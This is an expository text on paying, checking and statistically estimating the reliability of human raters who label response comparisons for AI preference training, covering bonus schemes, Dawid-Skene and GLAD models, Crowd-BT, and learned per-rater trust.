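Liu, Wang and colleagues model a rater who chooses her attentiveness $\eta$ after seeing the terms of pay. She values money and dislikes effort, and she dislikes each further increase in attentiveness at least as much as the last. She is risk-averse, so she would rather have a certain $10 than an even chance of $20. The company has to offer enough to make the job worth taking and make careful work more attractive to her than careless work.

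A company could pay raters a threshold bonus, which is a fixed sum for passing enough checks, or linear pay, which rises steadily with the share of checks passed. To compare them, suppose the company uses 107 repeats and careful raters have $\delta = 0.1$. It offers either $20 for at least 98 matches, or $20 multiplied by the share of matches.

| Increase in attentiveness | Expected gain under the threshold bonus | Expected gain under linear pay |
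|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.6 | Less than 1 cent | $0.90 |
| From 0.9 to 1.0 | About $10.50 | $0.90 |

The threshold gives a strong incentive to raters who are close to it and almost none to those far below. Linear pay gives everyone the same modest incentive, but even a rater who guesses gets half of the $20. The company could lower the base pay and increase the reward for each match, but this would make the rater's income less predictable. The reward has to be steeper when the check is less informative. With $c = 0.3$, it has to be three times as steep as with $c = 0.9$ to give the same incentive.

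Liu, Wang and colleagues measure each scheme against an ideal in which the company can see how attentive the rater is. They find that the shortfall in the company's benefit shrinks as it checks more items, at the following rates:

$$\text{threshold bonus: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}\right), \qquad \text{linear pay: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{I\,n}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of checks, and $\Theta$ means that, for large $n$, the shortfall shrinks at the same rate as the expression, up to constant factors. The Fisher information $I$ measures how much the company learns about attentiveness from one check. It equals $c^2/(1-c^2\eta^{*2})$, where $\eta^*$ is the attentiveness the company would choose in the ideal case. For repeats, $1-\delta$ replaces $c$.

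At these rates, increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 reduces the shortfall to about 25% of its original size under linear pay and 44% under a threshold bonus. No other contract can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than linear pay. If $\eta^* = 0.8$, a check with $c = 0.9$ carries about 18 times as much information as one with $c = 0.3$, so a company using linear pay would need roughly 18 times as many of the weaker checks to get the same result.

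Frick and colleagues' earlier analysis favoured threshold bonuses. When a rater has only a few levels of effort to choose from, the shortfall under a threshold bonus shrinks exponentially, as $e^{-\Theta(n)}$, because the company only has to tell those levels apart. But real raters can reduce their effort slightly, which is much harder to detect.

The rates describe what happens as the number of checks grows, so they don't establish that linear pay is better with only 20 checks. They also assume the rater is risk-averse. If she cared only about her average income, an appropriate linear contract would achieve the ideal result with any number of checks. In the model, the only way she can be careless is by guessing. In practice, paying for matches on repeats would also reward raters who keep notes or always choose the longer answer, so a company that pays for consistency would need gold questions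 or audits as well.

### When bonuses improved the work

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports several experiments on Mechanical Turk that tested when bonuses help. None of the tasks involved comparing AI responses, but the quality of the work could be measured in all of them. The base pay was usually $0.50.

| Task | Condition for a $1 bonus | Effect compared with base pay alone |
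|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos in an article | Find 75% of the typos that others found | 1.3 more typos found on average |
| Comparing 20 pairs of images | Judge 80% correctly | More correct answers |
| Transcribing handwriting | Get 90% of the words right in one of two images | No clear effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | Get 80%, 85% or 90% of the words right in half of the clips | No clear effect |

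For the image task, the researchers invited 800 workers and randomly assigned 200 to each of four pay schemes. The workers judged whether the two images in each pair were identical, and the researchers counted the correct answers. They offered one group $0.50 and another $1.50, neither with a bonus. They offered a third group $0.50 and, after the workers accepted the job, told them they would receive another $1 whatever they did. They offered the fourth group $0.50 plus $1 for judging at least 16 pairs correctly, a score that someone guessing would reach less than 1% of the time.

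The workers who had to earn the bonus did better than every other group (p < 0.005). Both groups guaranteed $1.50 did better than those who got $0.50, and whether the extra dollar came as a surprise made no clear difference. They therefore probably weren't working better to thank the employer for an unexpected gift.

In the typo experiment, a guaranteed extra dollar improved the work as much as the performance bonus did. But the bonus scheme cost less, at an average of $0.97 per worker compared with $1.50, because many workers didn't earn the bonus. Ho and colleagues suggest that higher guaranteed pay also works as an incentive on Mechanical Turk because workers fear that the employer will refuse to pay for poor work. When they promised to pay anyone who found at least one typo, workers on base pay alone found 1.5 fewer typos.

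The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact threshold for earning it. Workers who had to find 25% of the typos others found to earn the bonus found 1.1 more than workers offered no bonus, and those who had to find 75% found 1.2 more, though the first result could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.082). Requiring 100% produced no significant improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. A five-cent bonus had little effect, but each extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more typos found. Very small payments may even worsen performance. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered fewer questions correctly for a tiny bonus than for none.

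Bonuses had little effect on transcription for two reasons. Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, leaving little room for improvement. They managed only 75.4% for accented speech, but the extra care a bonus can encourage didn't help them understand words they couldn't make out.

Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot with fixed pay to see whether people who spend longer do better work. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found and 0.17 more correct image pairs, but time had no significant relationship with quality in either transcription task. Such a pilot could mislead someone collecting preferences for AI training if the slower raters are also more knowledgeable. The collector could instead give a random half of the raters twice as long on a set of gold questions and require them to use the time. If their accuracy improves,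 a bonus for careful work may be worth trying. If not, the money would be better spent on training, tools or more expert raters.

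## Estimating skill from overlapping labels

Gold questions and audits compare a rater's labels with answers that are already settled. Without such answers, a collector can still learn something about a rater's skill if several raters have labelled the same comparisons, because a rater who often disagrees with reliable colleagues is probably making mistakes. However, the collector needs the right answers to identify the reliable raters, and has only the raters' labels from which to infer those answers. Statistical methods address this circularity by estimating the raters' reliability and the right answers together.

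These methods assume every comparison has one true label. On a matter of taste, that label is only the prevailing opinion, and "skill" means how often a rater agrees with it.

### Weighing votes when skill is known

Suppose first that the collector knows how accurate each rater is, that the raters make their mistakes independently, and that either response is equally likely to be better. A vote for the first response from a rater with accuracy $a$ multiplies the odds in its favour by $a/(1-a)$, and a vote for the second divides them by the same amount. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

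$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first is better})}{P(\text{second is better})} = \sum_j s_j \ln\frac{a_j}{1-a_j},$$

where $s_j$ is $+1$ if rater $j$ chose the first response and $-1$ if she chose the second. Each vote therefore has the weight $\ln(a/(1-a))$, and the response with the larger total wins. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that this is the best possible rule under these assumptions.

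For example, three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 have weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. If the first rater prefers one response and the other two prefer the other, she outvotes them by 2.20 to 1.25. The odds that she is right are 9 to 3.5, a probability of 0.72. A plain majority vote would pick the other response, which has a 0.28 probability of being better.

A rater who chooses at random has a weight of zero. One who is right only 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, so her vote counts in favour of the response she rejected.

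### How agreement reveals skill

The collector doesn't know these accuracies, but she can see how often each pair of raters agree. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $m_{12}$ is twice their agreement rate minus 1, and $c_j = 2a_j - 1$, then $m_{12} = c_1c_2$. Three raters give three such equations, and solving them for the first rater gives

$$c_1 = \sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}.$$

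In the example, the first rater agrees with the second on 66% of comparisons and with the third on 58%, and the second and third agree with each other on 54%. The formula gives $c_1 = \sqrt{0.32 \times 0.16/0.08} = 0.8$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%.

Two raters would not be enough, because 66% agreement, for example, could come from raters who are 90% and 70% accurate or from two raters who are each 78% accurate. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), three raters are also enough for the more general model described next, under mild conditions and if they share enough comparisons.

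### Dawid and Skene's model

A single accuracy figure can't describe a rater who is biased towards one answer. Someone who favours whichever response comes second will be right more often when the second response is better. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, allowed for such bias in a model they developed for medical records, where several doctors had taken the same patient's history.

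Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix. The entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives label $k$ when the true label is $t$. The model also includes the frequency $\pi_t$ of each true label. If $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave comparison $i$, and $R_i$ is the set of raters who labelled it, the probability of all the observed labels is

$$L = \prod_i \sum_t \pi_t \prod_{j\in R_i} C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}.$$

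The sum over $t$ is there because nobody knows the true label. It also makes $L$ hard to maximise directly, so Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two easier steps. The expectation step treats the current matrices as correct and calculates the probability $\gamma_{it}$ that comparison $i$ has true label $t$:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_{j\in R_i} C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_{j\in R_i} C^{(j)}_{t',y_{ij}}}.$$

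The maximisation step treats those probabilities as correct and updates the matrices and frequencies by counting:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_{i} \gamma_{it}\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_{i} \gamma_{it}}, \qquad \pi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{it}.$$

The sums for $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ cover only the comparisons that rater $j$ labelled, and $\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=k]$ is 1 if she gave label $k$ and 0 otherwise. $N$ is the number of comparisons.

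*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the expectation step overturns a majority. Category 1 makes up 20% of items and category 2 makes up 80%. Two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The probabilities of the raters giving these labels are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1 if the true category is 1, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 if it is 2. Multiplying each set of probabilities together, and then by the category's frequency, gives 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2, so category 1 has only an 11% chance of being right. If the two categories were equally common, category 1 would still be less likely, with a 34% chance.

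### One round by hand

Suppose raters A, B and C each label six comparisons. The collector can start by using the share of votes for the first response as the probability that it is better.

| Comparison | A | B | C | Starting probability that the first is better | Probability after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First | First | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | First | First | Second | 67% | 89% |
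| 3 | First | Second | First | 67% | 78% |
| 4 | Second | Second | Second | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | Second | Second | First | 33% | 12% |
| 6 | Second | Second | Second | 0% | 2% |

The maximisation step comes first. The starting probabilities add up to $1 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac83$, so the first response is better in an estimated $\tfrac83 \div 6 \approx 44\%$ of the comparisons. B chose the first response in comparisons 1 and 2, whose probabilities add up to $1 + \tfrac23 = \tfrac53$. Her estimated chance of choosing the first response when it is better is therefore $\tfrac53 \div \tfrac83 = 62.5\%$. The other entries are calculated the same way.

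| Rater | Chooses the first when it is better | Chooses the second when it is better |
|---|---|---|
| A | 87.5% | 80% |
| B | 62.5% | 90% |
| C | 75% | 70% |

The expectation step then uses these figures to update the probabilities. For comparison 2, the two products are

$$\tfrac49 \times 0.875 \times 0.625 \times 0.25 = 0.0608 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac59 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.0078,$$

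so the first response is better with probability $0.0608/0.0686 = 89\%$. For comparison 3, the products are 0.1094 and 0.0300, which gives 78%.

Comparisons 2 and 3 each had two votes for the first response, but the probability that the first response is better is no longer the same in both. B seldom chooses the first response when the second is better, so her vote for the first in comparison 2 is strong evidence. Her vote for the second in comparison 3 is weaker evidence because she chooses the second response fairly often even when the first is better.

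A second maximisation step raises A's figures to 95% and 89% and lowers C's to 67% and 65%. If the collector keeps iterating, the estimates converge on A never being wrong, which six comparisons are far too few to establish.

Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the process can stop at a local maximum. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure", though Ibrahim and colleagues more recently report that it took 3.2 seconds on a dataset with 762 raters and 19,033 items.

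They also compare its error rate with that of majority voting on three datasets labelled by Mechanical Turk workers.

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Error, majority vote | Error, Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| RTE | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

The model helped on all three, though it still left almost a third of the TREC labels wrong. Some of the other methods compared did worse than a majority vote, including one with error rates of 52.0% on TREC and 39.8% on RTE.

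### Comparisons that differ in difficulty

Dawid and Skene's model uses the same confusion matrix for every comparison, but even a good rater will make more mistakes when two responses differ by one subtle error. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty in a model called GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). A rater with ability $\alpha_j$ labels a comparison with difficulty $d_i$ correctly with probability

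$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j/d_i}}.$$

A rater with $\alpha = 2$ is right 88% of the time when $d = 1$ and 62% of the time when $d = 4$. As difficulty increases, everyone's accuracy approaches 50%. A rater who usually picks the wrong response has negative ability. GLAD also uses EM, but its maximisation step has no simple counting formula, so it has to search numerically for the best abilities and difficulties.

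GLAD descends from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring tests. The simplest version, the Rasch model, uses the difference between ability $\theta_j$ and difficulty $b_i$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}.$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with the rater and the question as the two competitors. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the chance falls towards zero on harder questions. This is awkward for pairwise comparisons, where someone who has no idea which answer is better can still guess right half the time. GLAD also has to infer the correct answers, which an examiner would already know.

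In GLAD, a vote has the weight $\alpha_j/d_i$. Every rater's weight on a comparison is divided by the same difficulty, so difficulty changes how confident the collector should be in the winner but, if both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, not which one wins. Difficulty still affects the result through the estimates of ability, because a mistake on an easy comparison counts more against a rater than a mistake on a hard one.

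Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles, which Mechanical Turk workers classified as spontaneous or social. GLAD's labels matched those of two trained experts on 125 photographs, compared with 115 for majority voting.

### When hard comparisons go to good raters

Ignoring difficulty distorts skill estimates most when some raters get harder comparisons than others. Suppose skilled raters are right on 99% of easy comparisons and 80% of hard ones, and ordinary raters on 90% and 60%. If both groups get an equal mix, their accuracies are 89.5% and 75%. But if nine in ten of the skilled raters' comparisons are hard and nine in ten of the ordinary raters' are easy, the skilled raters' accuracy falls to about 82% and the ordinary raters' rises to 87%, even though the skilled raters are better at both kinds.

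A weighted vote based on those figures would then favour the less skilled raters. When a skilled and an ordinary rater disagree about a hard comparison, the skilled rater is right 73% of the time, but the overall accuracies imply a probability of only 40%.

Collectors create this problem when they send difficult questions to experts, though the practice is otherwise sensible. Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2018), in *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability with Crowdsourced Data*, automated it by repeatedly sending the most uncertain item to the rater with the highest estimated ability. They used GLAD, so their estimates accounted for difficulty, but they point out that a good rater whose ability is underestimated early on might never get another item and so could never correct the estimate.

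Even a model that accounts for difficulty needs both groups of raters to label some of the same comparisons. If skilled raters see only hard comparisons and ordinary raters see only easy ones, adding one point to the skilled raters' ability and one to the difficulty of the hard comparisons leaves every probability in the Rasch model unchanged. We then can't tell from the data how much better the skilled raters are. Assigning part of the work at random solves this, because ordinary raters then do some hard comparisons and skilled raters do some easy ones.

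### A claim that confusion matrices are enough

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid and Skene's model to the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. They score each rater by averaging the entries for correct answers in that rater's confusion matrix. They claim that, because they estimate the matrices and the true preferences together, these "reliability scores account for the difficulty of comparison tasks", so a rater who labelled many ambiguous comparisons isn't unfairly penalised.

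Their own formulas contradict this. Suppose that in every comparison a rater judges, the favoured response has a 60% chance of being better, and that the first response is favoured in half of them. If she always picks the favoured response, the maximisation step counts each choice as 60% right and 40% wrong, so she scores 60%. A rater who does the same on clear-cut comparisons scores close to 100%. Joint estimation does penalise a dissenting vote less when the comparison is ambiguous, but it also gives less credit for agreeing.

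*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that Dawid and Skene's model doesn't account for difficulty, and *HITSnDIFFs* (2024) describes it as unsuitable for sets of questions that all differ, such as an exam. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) derives Dawid and Skene's model from a larger one by removing the terms for difficulty.

Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters labelling 1,000 images, half of them hard. Every rater was right on the easy images, but good raters were right on 95% of the hard ones and poor raters on 54%. Majority voting got 11.2% of the images wrong, Dawid and Skene's model 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The published ratio of good to poor raters is 25 to 1, but a majority of such a crowd would almost never be wrong. With the opposite ratio, about two good raters and 48 poor ones, the majority would be wrong on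 about 10% of the images, so the published ratio is probably reversed.

Every rater labelled every image, so uneven assignment can't explain the difference. The easy images make the poor raters look better than they are. Over all the images, the poor raters are right 77% of the time and the good raters 97.5%, so one good rater's vote counts as much as three poor raters' votes. On the hard images, it should count as much as 18 of them.

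Huang and colleagues' training experiments don't rescue the claim, because they never compare their scores with those from a model that includes difficulty.

### How the estimates go wrong

EM usually starts from the majority vote, so it can treat a widespread error as the correct answer. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) lists a mostly reliable crowd as a condition for combining answers successfully. Suppose four general raters always prefer the longer answer, which is the better one only 40% of the time, while an expert checks the facts and is always right. EM will estimate that the general raters are always right and that the expert is right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

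Gold questions can expose this error. Whitehill and colleagues suggest fixing the probabilities of any known answers during EM, so that the votes can't change them. But each gold question counts as only one comparison. If a general rater gets all 10 gold questions wrong and agrees with the inferred answer on 990 other comparisons, her estimated accuracy is 99%. The collector should also calculate each rater's score on the gold questions alone. If that score differs widely from the EM estimate, the collector can restart EM from the gold scores, or fit separate confusion matrices for the kind of question the crowd gets wrong.

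Raters who copy each other cause a related problem, because the model treats their votes as independent. Suppose two people copy a rater with an accuracy of 0.7, and all three disagree with a rater whose accuracy is 0.9. The formula counts the copied vote three times and gives it a 59% chance of being right, when the true chance is 21%. Copying distorts estimated accuracies even more. If one rater always copies another, the three-rater formula gives both an accuracy of 100%, whatever their real skill.

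Such dependence may also arise when raters have had the same training. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a remedy in which software groups raters whose answers are correlated, estimates one answer for each group, and then combines these estimates. Assigning raters at random also helps by keeping copiers apart. If 10 of 100 raters copy one another and each comparison goes to three raters at random, only 2.6% of comparisons will go to two or more copiers. Neither remedy works against a bias that all the raters share.

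Estimates based on few labels are unreliable even when the raters are independent. A rater who gets 80 of 100 gold questions right has a 95% interval of about 72% to 88%. (Passonneau and Carpenter give 74% to 86%, which is too narrow.) With 8 right out of 10, the interval is roughly 49% to 94%. Huang and colleagues found that most of the raters with very low scores in MultiPref had labelled very few comparisons. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record as a substitute. The scores they report for HelpSteer2, from 0.48 to 0.70, may therefore mix several people's work.

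The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average of all raters. If a rater gets $r$ of $n$ comparisons right and the average accuracy is $\bar a$, her adjusted accuracy is

$$\hat a = \frac{r + m\bar a}{n+m}.$$

This is equivalent to adding $m$ imaginary labels of average quality. With $\bar a = 0.7$ and $m = 20$, a rater who is right on her only two comparisons has an estimated accuracy of 73% instead of 100%, while one who is right on 180 of 200 has 88% instead of 90%. An $m$ of 20 is appropriate if raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Statisticians call this adjustment a prior, and in EM it applies to each row of the confusion matrix. All these estimates also assume that a rater's accuracy stays constant over time.

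Finally, a rater who thinks the button for the better response is for the worse one still gives useful labels. In Whitehill and colleagues' tests, GLAD gave such raters negative ability and reversed their labels automatically. But if everyone's labels are reversed, the data look the same as if no one had reversed them. In the three-rater formula, these two cases correspond to the positive and negative square roots. To choose between them, the collector has to assume that most raters do better than chance, build that assumption into the prior, or check with a few gold questions.

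Researchers can also swap labels themselves. Huang and colleagues define +1 as a preference for response B, then select response A when the estimated preference is +1. Their results suggest that their code was consistent, but someone collecting data who followed the text literally would train a system to prefer the worse responses.

### How much overlap to buy

Extra labels on the same item quickly become less useful. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much they improved predictions in three collections of emotion labels. The second extra label reduced prediction error only 32% to 38% as much as the first did. At all 15 budget levels tested, spreading labels across more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant at 14 of them. These results may not hold for preference data.

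Clear comparisons also need fewer labels than close ones. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) studied preferences among spoken responses and among written ones. One person's rating matched the full panel's choice on 76–78% of prompts where an AI system's ratings of the responses were far apart, and on 49–52% where the AI ratings were close. The paper recommends two raters for prompts where the AI ratings are far apart and three for the others.

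A collector can keep buying labels for a comparison until one response leads by two votes. If every rater is independently right 70% of the time, the first two labels agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, and if they disagree, the count starts again from a tie. The rule therefore needs $2/0.58 = 3.4$ labels on average, and the winner is right with probability $0.49/0.58 = 84.5\%$. A fixed panel of five is right 83.7% of the time and costs almost 50% more. The collector should stop at six labels, since a comparison still tied by then is probably a close call.

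Zhao and colleagues also found in their simulation that buying labels selectively saves money. They began with two labels on each of 750 items, then bought more for the most uncertain items. Their method reached almost 100% accuracy with about 4.4 labels per item, compared with 7.3 when they went through the items in order and chose raters at random. The good raters in the simulation were very accurate, so real savings may be smaller.

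Measuring the raters calls for more overlap per comparison. Suppose again that everyone is right 70% of the time. A gold question provides $1/(0.7 \times 0.3) = 4.76$ units of Fisher information about a rater's accuracy. If two other raters stand in for the known answer, they disagree 42% of the time and reveal nothing. The other 58% of the time they agree, and their answer is right with probability 84.5%. The rater then matches them with probability $0.7 \times 0.845 + 0.3 \times 0.155 = 0.638$, and each extra point of accuracy raises that probability by 0.69 points. The information is therefore

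$$0.58 \times \frac{0.69^2}{0.638 \times 0.362} = 1.19,$$

or a quarter of what a gold question provides. With four other raters, the same calculation gives 2.01, or 42%. To match 100 gold questions, which measure a 70% rater's accuracy to within about 9 points either way, she would need to label about 400 comparisons in groups of three raters or 240 in groups of five. These are minimum figures because the calculation treats the other raters' accuracies as known.

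For a project with 20 raters and 10,000 comparisons, a reasonable plan is to assign 960 comparisons at random to five raters each. This takes 4,800 labels and gives every rater 240 shared comparisons. Labelling the other 9,040 comparisons once each brings the total to 13,840 labels, while using the two-vote rule on them brings it to about 36,000. Once the collector has estimated each rater's accuracy from the shared comparisons, they can weight the votes in the two-vote rule. Two votes from raters who are 70% accurate have a combined weight of 1.69, which is less than the weight of one vote from a rater who is 90% accurate.

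## Estimating skill when each comparison is labelled once

In the plan for 20 raters and 10,000 comparisons, most comparisons could receive a single label. Single labels are common in preference data because labelling a pair again costs as much as labelling a new one and usually improves the reward model less. Feedback from users can rarely include a second label, since each user asks her own question and nobody else sees the answers. Dawid and Skene's model can't estimate skill from single labels because it needs several raters to judge the same items.

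### Comparing raters through the reward model

A reward model scores a response from its content, so training on one rater's comparisons also changes its scores for responses that other raters judged. Suppose hundreds of raters have rejected answers that cite invented sources, and the model has learned to give such answers low scores. If another rater prefers one of these answers in a comparison that only she saw, her choice conflicts with the model's scores. The collector can therefore check her against all the other raters without any shared comparisons.

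A large model may also memorise a rater's labels and then appear to agree with her. To prevent this, the collector can divide the raters into ten groups and score each group with a model trained only on the other nine.

An early method for combining scores and rater quality is Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, developed for ranking a fixed set of objects. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two scores and $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing the first object. If a rater reports the choice that this formula describes with probability $q$, and the opposite choice otherwise, then

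$$P(\text{first}) = q\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-\Delta) = \tfrac12 + (2q-1)\left(\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\right).$$

This is the attentiveness formula with $\eta = 2q-1$, except that $\eta$ can now be negative. A rater with $q = 0.5$ is guessing, and one with $q = 0$ reverses every choice.

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on simulated raters comparing 100 objects. With one label on each of 4,000 pairs, it ordered up to 95.5% of object pairs correctly. With 20 labels on each of 200 pairs, it ordered at most 81.0% correctly. Its estimates of rater quality correlated about equally well with the true values in both cases (roughly 0.96 and 0.97), so repeated labels were unnecessary for measuring these raters.

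However, each object appeared in about 80 comparisons, whereas an AI response often appears in only one. If every response had its own score, the fit could set the scores to match whatever the rater chose, and no label would lower a rater's estimated skill. Single labels can reveal skill only because a reward model has to score similar responses similarly.

### Poor judgement and inattention

The rationality parameter $\beta_j$ describes a different kind of imperfect rater:

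$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_j(r_1-r_2)\right).$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses. A larger $\beta_j$ means rater $j$ responds more strongly to a difference in quality. If $\beta_j$ is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is negative, she tends to choose the worse response.

A rater with $\eta = 0.6$ and one with $\beta = 0.57$ make mistakes equally often when the score difference is 1, but not when it is larger.

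| Score difference | Mistakes by a standard rater ($\eta = \beta = 1$) | Mistakes with $\eta = 0.6$ | Mistakes with $\beta = 0.57$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 27.2% | 24.2% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 21.1% | 9.3% |
| 8 | less than 0.1% | 20.0% | 1.0% |

The rater with low $\beta$ reads both responses and gets easy pairs right, but has trouble seeing small differences. The rater with low $\eta$ doesn't read two in five pairs, so she misses even obvious differences in those pairs.

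A collector can therefore use easy pairs to tell inattentive experts from careful novices, which is impossible with a single question. To distinguish the two raters in the table with a 5% risk of error each way, she would need about 95 pairs whose scores differ by 4. She could also fit both parameters at once by replacing $\sigma(\Delta)$ in the attentiveness formula with $\sigma(\beta_j\Delta)$. But both approaches rely on accurate scores. A novice who holds a common misconception will make mistakes even on pairs that experts find easy, and so will look inattentive.

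Tests on real labels don't favour either formula. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared an EM method for estimating $\beta$ with Crowd-BT and plain Bradley–Terry, using crowd workers' judgements of which of two people looked older and which of two passages was harder to read.

| Task | Workers | Comparisons | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Rationality parameter |
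|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of faces | 4,091 | 250,249 | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Difficulty of passages | 624 | 11,763 | 68.0% | 70.0% | 69.6% |

The percentages are the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly. Modelling the workers raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. In the face data, workers who failed gold questions had already been removed, which left less for the models to correct. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated bad workers, up to 44% of the total, the methods that estimate reliability kept most of their accuracy, while plain Bradley–Terry lost much of its accuracy. Modelling raters will therefore probably bring only a modest gain if they have already been screened.

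Neither formula handles bias well. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) points out that Crowd-BT treats a biased worker as a random one. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response gets a $q$ near 0.5, so her labels have almost no effect on the model's estimates. That is reasonable if the software shuffles positions. The paper's own model adds a term for features that shouldn't matter, such as position on the screen, and estimates how much each worker relies on them. A collector could add response length in the same way, but longer answers are sometimes better, so the model might remove a legitimate preference along with the bias.

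### Scores and rationality share a scale

The choice probability depends only on $\beta_j$ multiplied by the score difference. If every rater has $\beta = 1$ and two responses' scores differ by 1, raters choose the higher-scored one 73% of the time. The probability is the same if every rater has $\beta = 0.5$ and the scores differ by 2. Doubling every score difference and halving every $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of comparison data can determine the scale of both.

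Researchers fix the scale by convention. Shejole and colleagues adjust the scores after each round so that they average zero and have a root-mean-square of 1, then rescale every $\beta$ to compensate. Another convention is to set the largest $\beta$ to 1, so the most responsive rater in the group has a value of 1 even if that rater is mediocre.

The convention affects reinforcement learning, although it doesn't change which response has the higher score. In the idealised case given earlier, training multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. With a penalty strength of $\lambda = 0.5$, a score difference of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and a difference of 2 by 55. A developer who changes the convention therefore has to adjust $\lambda$.

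In Crowd-BT, the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve fixes the scale of the scores, because no change in $q$ can offset doubled scores on both easy and hard pairs. But under both formulas, reversing every score and every rater at once leaves the data equally probable.

### Learning whom to trust

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train a reward model and a $\beta$ for each rater together. They call $\beta$ "trust". Let $y$ be 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 if she chose the second. In the basic version of the method, each label changes the two quantities in proportion to

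$$\text{trust: } \left(y-\sigma(\beta_j\Delta)\right)\Delta, \qquad \text{score difference: } \beta_j\left(y-\sigma(\beta_j\Delta)\right).$$

If a rater has $\beta = 1$ and the model scores the first response in a pair 2 points higher, the model predicts an 88% chance that she will choose it. The change in her trust is proportional to 0.24 if she does and to −1.76 if she chooses the other response. For a rater who guesses, these values average −0.76, so her trust falls until it reaches zero, where her labels no longer change it on average. If a rater consistently chooses the lower-scored response, her trust keeps falling and becomes negative.

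If the model estimates that a rater reverses her choices, it raises the score of the response she rejected. The method therefore gains information from her labels, whereas a filter would discard them.

This depends on the model's early scores pointing in the right direction. If they are backwards, trust shifts from reliable raters to reversed ones, which pushes the scores further in the wrong direction. To avoid this, Hosseini and colleagues start every score at zero and give every rater equal positive trust. The first step is then an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, and the direction of its scores depends on whether reliable or reversed raters are the larger group.

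The test used simulated raters, who each labelled 256 pairs that no other rater saw. The table gives the percentage of 200 runs in which the learned scores were in the right direction.

| Raters | Scores start at zero | Scores start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one guessing | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

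With ten raters, the zero start succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, but failed when reversed raters were the majority. Guessers had little effect unless the numbers of reliable and reversed raters were almost equal.

When most raters are wrong, a few comparisons with known answers (gold pairs) can help recover the correct ranking. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, raters were right a third of the time on average. Crowd-BT ordered 10.9% of pairs correctly when it started by assuming that everyone was reliable, and 89.7% when it started from each rater's accuracy on five gold pairs. Five pairs give only a rough estimate of one rater's accuracy, but across 100 raters they were enough to distinguish the right ranking from its reverse.

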